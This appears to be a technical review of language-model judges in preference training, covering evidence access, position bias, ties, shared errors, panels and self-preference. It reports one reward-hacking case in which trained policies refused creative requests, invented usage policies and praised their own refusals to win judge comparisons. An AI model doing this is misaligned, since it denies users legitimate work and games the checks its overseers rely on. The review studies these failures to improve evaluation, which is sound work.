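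The 17 judges were older open models. Gains were largest for weak judges such as the base version of Llama 3 8B, whose deviations were hard to separate from people's preferences. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B showed no gain. NAOD is therefore worth considering mainly for developers who already have thousands of comparisons with both kinds of label. For everyone else, the bias formula is more useful than the selection method, because the formula shows what to measure. Most of the improvement has to come from setting up the judge well.

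### What the judge is shown

Judge prompts often contain the user's request and the answers, but leave out the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results that the policy had. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about home building and then told the user that the passages gave no cost for adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price per square foot.

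Three judges, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8, assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the document made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

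A reference answer can be a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, giving a judge the article raised its balanced accuracy to 0.769, but adding a correct human-written summary lowered it to 0.618. The judge began to flag true sentences that the reference summary omitted. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while the supporting text raised it to 0.852. References therefore suit maths and factual questions better than open-ended requests.

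The source must also match the question. On answers with no errors, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per answer without a source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a document from a different question. Showing the judge only the three sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer.

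Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in single texts, so the size of these effects may differ when a judge compares two answers. The underlying problem is the same, because a judge that isn't shown the system prompt has no reason to mark down an answer for breaking a rule in it.

### Model strength and reasoning

A stronger judge helps most when careful reading can show which answer is better. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 46.6% for a leading conventional reward model, which did worse than guessing.

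A stronger judge helps less with matters of taste. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes on data-analysis reports with the verdicts of three recent judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with people on 66.2% of 500 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. People often disagree with one another too, so these rates alone don't prove the judges wrong. But the disagreements followed a pattern, with people choosing the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7%. The judges favoured analyses with more tool calls and generated files more often than people did.

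Newer models are not always better judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) ranked 54 judges by their correlation with human ratings, and the older Llama 3 70B came first at 0.880, just ahead of GPT-4.5 at 0.874.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict can lead to very different policies from judges that don't, even if the two kinds score about the same on a fixed test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen 3 judges on labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed only slightly in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b. When policies were trained with the non-reasoning judges, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges received high scores from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b.

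The high scores were misleading. The policies had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. One 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash this way on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1. A person who asked for a story would presumably prefer almost any story to a refusal. Reasoning improved the result as measured by another model, but the experiment included no human labels to show whether the policies got better for people.

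### Rubrics and repeated scoring

A short instruction about what matters can make a judge more accurate at almost no extra cost. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, where the judge has to give the best of four answers the highest score. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time with a generic prompt. Adding one sentence for each category, such as an instruction to check whether mathematical reasoning is valid, raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer instead raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5% with both techniques, and averaging three scores rather than eight gave most of the benefit.

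The benchmark counts ties as errors, and averaging eight scores cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Much of the gain from averaging probably comes from breaking ties, so a judge that compares two answers directly may gain less. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that averaging may not remove a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first.

Developers should be careful about letting models write or improve the rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarified rubrics without human labels, and found that judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on model-written rubrics correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human-written ones.

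Human labels seem to help more than extra judges, and a panel adds little when its members make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge tuned on human preferences predicted human verdicts more accurately than a majority vote of eight untuned judges.

### Answer order and ties

Many judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare news summaries of similar length in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

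The layout also affected which position had the advantage. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight settings, the summary next to the article had the advantage.

Stronger models still show position bias, and its size varies greatly between judges. *Tampered ML* (2026) found one of its clearest position effects in Claude Opus 4.6. In tests on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the answer shown second in both orders, and only one on which it chose the answer shown first both times. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

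Position bias tends to be strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Acquisition rules that seek near-ties, or pair excellent answers with each other, therefore send the judge more comparisons that answer order could decide than large-gap rules do. Removing pairs with similar wording is unlikely to help, because Zarei and colleagues found almost no difference in similarity between pairs whose verdict flipped and those whose verdict didn't.

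The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and accept a winner only if the verdicts match. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this and picks a winner at random when the verdicts conflict. This suits a tournament, which needs a winner, but random labels add noise to training data. Recording a conflict as half a vote for each answer gives the same average label without that noise.

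Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal". With a simple prompt, this option alone increased inconsistency between the two orders in six of eight settings. A more elaborate version had the judge analyse both summaries on each criterion before choosing a winner or "equal". It reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either change. But it produced a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of the criterion-level comparisons, and most of the rest were consistent ties. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless for training. The study had no human labels to check whether the ties were justified.

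*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people on Chatbot Arena called ties at a median rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. Judges that score each answer separately can produce far more ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Where the scores tied but the reference label had a winner, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, which means many of those ties came from a coarse scale.

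When pairs are selected over several rounds, discarding ties can waste labels. The selector isn't trained on a discarded pair, so it stays uncertain about that pair and may pick similar ones in the next round. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer can teach the selector that people see little difference between them. Du and colleagues similarly counted half of the judge's tie probability toward each answer.

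### A test on the selected comparisons

Developers can test the complete set-up before any of the judge's labels enter training:

1. Fix the judge's model, prompt, evidence and tie rule. Run the selector on the real pool with the planned acquisition rule.
2. Draw a random sample from the selected comparisons and another from the whole pool. Ask several members of the target population to label each comparison. Give them the same evidence as the judge and a tie option, but hide its verdict.
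3. Run the judge on both samples in both orders, and count the flips and ties.
4. For each sample, calculate the judge's agreement with people and its signed errors. A signed error is, for example, how often the judge picks the longer answer minus how often people do. Repeat this for confident tone, refusals, formatting and other features that the policy could exploit, and for each main type of prompt.
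5. Group the comparisons by how strongly people agreed with one another. Within each group, compare the judge with a person whose labels did not count towards the human verdict.

The signed errors are necessary because agreement alone can miss the bias. In the coding and advice example, the judge might agree with people on 67% of comparisons in each half, and therefore on 67% of any mix of the two. If people choose the longer answer half the time, the judge chooses it 50% of the time in the pool but 56% among the selected pairs, a 6-point bias that the agreement rate doesn't show.

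The grouping in step 5 follows *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which warns that pooling human labels and selecting items by disagreement can both affect how good a judge appears. If the selector picks disputed comparisons, even a good judge will have lower agreement than on the pool, and so will any individual person. A judge that scores well below the held-out person on comparisons where people mostly agree has a more serious problem.

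Developers should decide before the test how large a signed error they will accept. If the judge exceeds the limit, they should check first for missing evidence, then the rubric, and then the choice of model. If the error remains, they can send comparisons of that kind to people or change the acquisition rule to pick fewer of them. Each revised set-up needs a fresh sample, because a prompt adjusted to fit one set of human labels will look better on that set than it is. The samples should also include answers from a short trial run of policy training, since tricks like the invented usage policies may not appear in the original pool.

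## Measuring the errors the selector and judge share

Human labels on the selected comparisons show how often the judge is wrong, but not whether the selector is wrong about the same comparisons or how many others it gets wrong and never sends to the judge. A preference loop corrects a selector's mistake only if the acquisition rule picks that comparison and the judge labels it correctly.

### Errors never sent and errors repeated

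An uncertainty-based rule skips comparisons where the selector is confidently wrong, so even a good judge can't correct those errors. The rule does send the judge comparisons where the selector is unsure, but the judge may pick the same wrong answer as the selector and so confirm the mistake.

Suppose a selector is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons. The acquisition rule sends 3,000 comparisons to the judge, including 1,200 of the errors, and the judge repeats 600 of those errors. After labelling, 1,400 errors remain: the 600 that the judge repeated and 800 that the rule never sent. A perfect judge would fix the 600, but fixing the 800 would require a different acquisition rule or a person. If the reward model in the routing experiment by Xu and colleagues was confident in its safety errors on RewardBench, a better judge would not have fixed those errors either.

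### How correlation hides errors

In a second invented example, the judge labels all 10,000 comparisons, so selection plays no part. The selector is wrong on 2,000 and the judge on 1,500. If their errors are independent, the judge is also wrong on 15% of the 2,000 comparisons the selector gets wrong, so they share 300 errors. The two models disagree on the judge's other 1,200 errors, so checking the disagreements would find them.

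Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that are not independent:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate at which both models err is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.1014, or about 1,014 comparisons.

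| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,800 | 7,514 |
| Only the selector wrong | 1,700 | 986 |
| Only the judge wrong | 1,200 | 486 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 1,014 |
| Agreement between the models | 71.0% | 85.3% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 11.9% |

The two models now disagree on only 486 of the judge's errors. Both models are exactly as accurate as before, but a developer without human labels would probably prefer the correlated pair because its models agree more often.

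### Where shared errors come from

Models can learn the same mistake from the same data. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples. The Decider may therefore have learned from a model closely related to Luna, even though Luna and the Decider come from different companies.

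Common ancestry has a similar effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Public information about ancestry is a poor guide to shared errors, though. Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

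In a preference loop, the selector and judge also share errors because the selector trains on the judge's labels. Suppose that on some kind of comparison the judge picks the more confident answer 90% of the time, while people pick it 40% of the time. The selector's training loss is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of 0.9, so every member of its ensemble moves toward 0.9. The selector becomes more certain, and it predicts the judge's choices better but people's choices worse.

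Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models.

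Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on correct labels for comparison. The models trained on the smaller model's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the comparison models got right and the smaller model got wrong. They correctly answered 42.2% of those that the smaller model got right and the comparison models got wrong. A judge can therefore teach the selector something new, but the selector probably learns some of the judge's mistakes too. These tasks had correct answers, and the experiment didn't involve repeated rounds of selection.

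### What each measure needs from people

Researchers use several measures of shared error, which require different human labels. The values below are for the example with a correlation of 0.5.

| Measure | Definition | Value | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error rate | Share of all comparisons on which both models are wrong | 10.1% | A random sample of the comparisons on which the models agree |
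| Repeat rate | Share of the selector's errors that the judge repeats | 51% | A random sample of all comparisons |
| Error correlation | Correlation between the models' errors, with each comparison marked 0 for right and 1 for wrong | 0.50 | A random sample of all comparisons |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | Agreement beyond what the two accuracies predict, as a share of the most possible | 0.49 | Enough to estimate each model's accuracy |
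| Agreement when both err | Share of joint errors on which both give the same wrong answer | 100% | A random sample of all comparisons |

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which suits multiple-choice questions. This measure is useless for a comparison with two answers and no ties, because there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

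Goel and colleagues' measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), adjusts for the agreement expected if the two models were independent. In the example, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71. Observed agreement is 0.853, so the similarity is (0.853 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.49. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. When there are two options and only the final choices are available, it reduces to the calculation above, which is an older measure called error consistency.

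Two-answer comparisons also offer a shortcut. When the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so:

shared error rate = (p₁ + p₂ − disagreement rate) / 2

Developers can count how often the selector and judge disagree across the whole pool without human labels. They need human labels only to estimate each model's error rate. If they want only the shared error rate, they need labels only for comparisons on which the models agree.

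*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the models' scores can replace those labels. If every model adds the same bonus to confident answers, the scores look the same as they would if confident answers really were that much better. The proof splits each model's error into a shared part, c, and an independent part, u. The average error of J models then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while their disagreement is (J − 1)/J × Var(u). With four models and both variances equal to 1, these come to 1.25 and 0.75. If Var(c) rises to 4, the variance of the average error rises to 4.25 and disagreement stays at 0.75. Disagreement within a selector's ensemble likewise doesn't measure the error its models share.

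When the reference is another model, its independent noise looks like an error that all the tested models share, while any bias it has in common with them hides their shared error. The same paper compared two reference models from different families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a result on open-ended prompts could depend heavily on which reference the auditor chose.

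Wrong human labels can also inflate the correlation, especially for accurate models. Suppose two judges make independent errors on a test in which 3% of the reference labels are wrong. If each judge is truly wrong 5% of the time, their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.33. The correlation is only about 0.01 if each is wrong 35% of the time. Showing that better models share more of their errors therefore requires very clean labels.

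### A lower bound without labels

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they are wrong about the same claim, whichever it is. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their shared error.

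The tests covered 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, after a correction for some models' habit of answering "yes". Contradictions in the models' answers proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. They didn't reveal most of the other errors because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

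The method is much less useful in a preference loop where a reward model scores each answer separately. Such a model can't rate A above B and also B above A, so none of its errors are contradictions of this kind and the bound is zero. The method is better suited to comparing two judges that read both answers together, since each may favor whichever answer comes first and so contradict itself when the order is swapped.

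Low confidence can help find shared errors among the claims that two models both accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims from least to most confident, using the lower of the two models' confidence scores, which they read from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. But this ranking puts errors that both models are confident about last.

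### How alike models' errors are

Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of it.

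Those results concern models that answer questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority view of 100 people per item, which makes stray labelling errors unlikely to matter. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

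effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

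Kohli also checked whether the judges simply failed together on items that people found hard. Dividing the items into three levels of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. Even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent votes was 2.67. The test would not detect any items that are hard for models but easy for people.

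*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that, on preference comparisons, ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The ten judges were five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and their average error correlation was 0.21. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average accuracy of 92% on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, but their error correlation was higher, at 0.56.

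The 0.56 correlation may be too high. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because models helped produce its reference labels in several categories, and when judges are 92% accurate, a few wrong labels would change the correlation a lot. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose correlation is much less sensitive to wrong labels. The correlation among the three stronger judges was also high on safety comparisons, at 0.60, where their accuracy was only 71%. That could be because the judges' preferences really differ from people's, or because many people would dispute the labels.

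### Errors made with confidence

Average correlations don't show whether judges repeat the errors that an uncertainty rule would skip. The most relevant evidence comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who tested the Decider and Jev, a similar model from TypeSafe. Both models return a confidence with each judgment, much like a selector, but they rate answers against written criteria instead of comparing them.

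The researchers took each model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 errors per model, and checked what three language-model judges had answered. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same three developers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

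Raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items that several people had rated. The judges also read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten, while the raters had followed the original instructions. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of the rewritten criteria, and 96% is probably too pessimistic for comparisons on which people clearly agree.

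Even so, the errors that an uncertainty rule never sends to a judge may be the ones the judge is least likely to correct. For Jev, the repeat rate on all seven sets was highest where its confidence was highest. As a result, routing uncertain items to a language-model judge saved money but added little accuracy. With the basic judges, routing beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data. On RewardBench, Xu and colleagues' router was also slightly less accurate than its judge alone. Sending the judge more of the confident comparisons may therefore fix few of the remaining errors, which take human labels to find.

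### Whether a judge from another developer helps

Developers often choose a judge from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed.

| Study | Measure | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Agreement when both err | 6.6 points higher | baseline |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Agreement when both err | 2.2 points higher | baseline |
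| Kohli, sentence pairs | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong judges on RewardBench 2 | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Kim and colleagues estimated their differences with a regression that also accounts for accuracy. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer, and a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. This may explain much of the conflict, because Hossain and colleagues compared only strong models, where any benefit from changing developer could be too small to see. Their same-developer figure also comes from only three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

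A lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, when the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' activations, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

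Accuracy can easily outweigh independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong judges and small open-weight ones, which sounds ideal. Suppose the selector from the example, with its 2,000 errors, could use either of two judges:

- A weak judge is wrong on 34% of comparisons, with an error correlation of 0.07. It shares 813 errors with the selector and makes 2,587 others.
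- A strong judge is wrong on 8%, with an error correlation of 0.5. It shares 703 errors and makes 97 others.

The strong judge is better in both respects. When two judges are similarly accurate, a sensible default is to use the one from a different developer than the selector's. But a different developer is weak evidence that the judge's errors are independent of the selector's, so developers should measure how much the errors overlap.

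### Whether a panel of judges helps

Panels involve the same trade-off. Kohli's nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. Weighting the votes by accuracy made almost no difference, and picking one judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Developers need human labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when they have none.

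Mixing strong and weak judges adds independence but may not improve the verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel had the highest accuracy, 71.3%, compared with 69.0% for the five small models. Each gap is about seven comparisons, which is too small to show which panel is more accurate.

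The average correlation among judges can fall, making a panel look more independent, even as the panel becomes less accurate. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on some comparisons so that the answers chosen by judges with strong position bias became wrong. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the accuracy of the panel's most widely supported verdicts fell to 79%. Auditors should therefore look for groups of judges that fail together on one kind of comparison.

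Panels give some protection against a policy that exploits one judge. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the average of five reward models overstated the quality of the winning answer less than single models did, and chose a correct maths answer 2.8 percentage points more often. The answer generator got only about 3% of its attempts right, so this is a narrow test. Disagreement within a panel is also a useful sign that its verdict may be wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 63.1% of the items with any disagreement, compared with 90.9% of the unanimous ones.

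### Measuring the pair directly

Most of these studies compare judges with each other or compare models that answer fixed questions. None compares a reward-model selector with the judge whose labels it trains on. Xu and colleagues came close, using a reward model trained on human preferences and a separate judge, but they reported each model's accuracy and not how often both were wrong on the same comparison. The two models' error rates on RewardBench were 12.7% and 7.7%, so both could have been wrong on anywhere from 0% to 7.7% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 1.0%.

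A developer who has both models can measure the overlap:

1. Save the current selector and draw a random sample from the whole pool. For each comparison, record the selector's choice, its uncertainty, and whether the acquisition rule would send it.
2. Ask the judge to label the whole sample, including the comparisons that the rule would skip.
3. Sort the sample into four groups, according to whether the rule would send the comparison and whether the two models agree.
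4. Ask several members of the target population to label a random part of each group, without seeing either model's choice. If labels are scarce, begin with the two groups in which the models agree, because these hold all the shared errors.
5. Weight each group by its size in the pool, then calculate the error rates, the shared error rate and the error correlation. Repeat the calculation for comparisons on which people nearly all agree, since disputed labels can distort it.
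6. Calculate the repeat rate separately for the selector's most confident errors. Compare it with how often the judge makes the same mistake on similar comparisons that the selector gets right.

Suppose the models agree on 85.3% of the pool and people reject the agreed answer in 48 of 400 sampled cases. The shared error rate is then 0.853 × 48/400, or about 10.2%. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items, but it averaged over 36 pairs of judges, so a single pair will probably need more items.

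The groups that the rule skips are the most informative. If the selector and judge disagree on these groups and people side with the judge, a different acquisition rule could fix the errors without more human labels. If the two models agree and people reject their answer, sending more comparisons to the same judge would only add wrong labels.

Developers should repeat the measurement on new comparisons after the selector has trained on the judge's labels. To find out how much of any increase in correlation comes from the judge's labels, they can train a second copy of the selector on human labels for the same training comparisons. If only the first copy's errors become more correlated with the judge's, training on the judge's labels is creating errors that the two models didn't share at the start.

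## Testing whether the judge favours its own or related answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher than their quality warrants. Measuring it requires a reference verdict to compare against, ideally from people. If people find two sets of answers equally good and the judge picks its own 60% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points, because an unbiased judge would pick its own 50% of the time.

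### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's. It picks its own 70 times, and people also prefer its answers in 70 comparisons, so there is no gap. A weaker judge picks its own answers 50 times, but people prefer them in 35 comparisons, so it has a 15-point gap despite its lower win rate.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If the panel was right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although comparing it with Llama alone would suggest mild self-preference.

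A gap of zero can also hide errors. The first judge's 70 wins might include 63 of the 70 comparisons it deserved to win and 7 of the 30 it deserved to lose. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge picks its own answer at rate l when that answer is better and at rate h when it is worse. In the example, 0.3 × 0.233 − 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0. Self-preference can do harm only when the judge picks its own answer even though it is worse, so recent studies focus on h.

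### Bias or a hard question

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a judge is right to favour its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on maths, factual questions and code, using comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own maths answer, it was right 97% of the time, so most of a strong model's preference for its own answers on such tasks is justified. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions.

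Roytburg and colleagues point out that a model that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how the judge's probabilities changed. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Only that difference can count as self-preference, and it was measured on just 20 questions. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, about 10% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and roughly half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

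The correction also reversed a trend. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended requests from AlpacaEval:

| Judge size (parameters) | Probability given to its own worse answers | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
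| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, so it gave every bad answer about a 50% chance of being picked. This probably explains why Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased. They measured the gap between how often a judge picks its own answers and how often a reference panel picks them, and found 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A judge that guesses will pick its own answers half the time, which produces a gap of 42 points if the panel picks them 8% of the time. Larger judges make fewer errors, but authorship accounts for a larger share of the errors they make.

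The 10% figure is uncertain, partly because other models supplied the reference labels for the open-ended tasks. The replacement answers only had to lose to the same opponent, so they could be better or worse than the judge's own. If a replacement came from a related model, the subtraction also removed any preference the judge had for related models. Roytburg and colleagues have shown that earlier studies overstated the bias, but the remaining bias will differ in size between judges.

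Comparing a judge's choices with people's doesn't remove the problem of difficulty either. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the 1,960 comparisons in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the 278 in which they preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among eight judges. However, GPT-4's answers had won 88% of these votes, so many of its 278 losses may have been close calls or careless votes, where any good judge would have disagreed with the voters.

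A wrong label does the same damage to the training loop whether the judge favoured its own answer or found the question too hard. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because removing the judge's own answers won't help with questions it can't answer.

### Comparing several judges on the same answers

Another way to control for quality is to check whether judges rate answers from their own family higher than other judges rate the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measured family preference. The table shows the average vote share for answers from two of the families.

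| | Qwen 2.5 answers | Yi 1.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the same family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Naive gap (first row minus second) | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Corrected gap (first row minus third) | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges raised their own family's share by the same amount. The naive gap makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased because every judge gave Qwen's answers more support than Yi's. The corrected gap averaged 6.7 points over the four families, and it persisted when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. The average fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, so it depends a good deal on which judges are on the panel.

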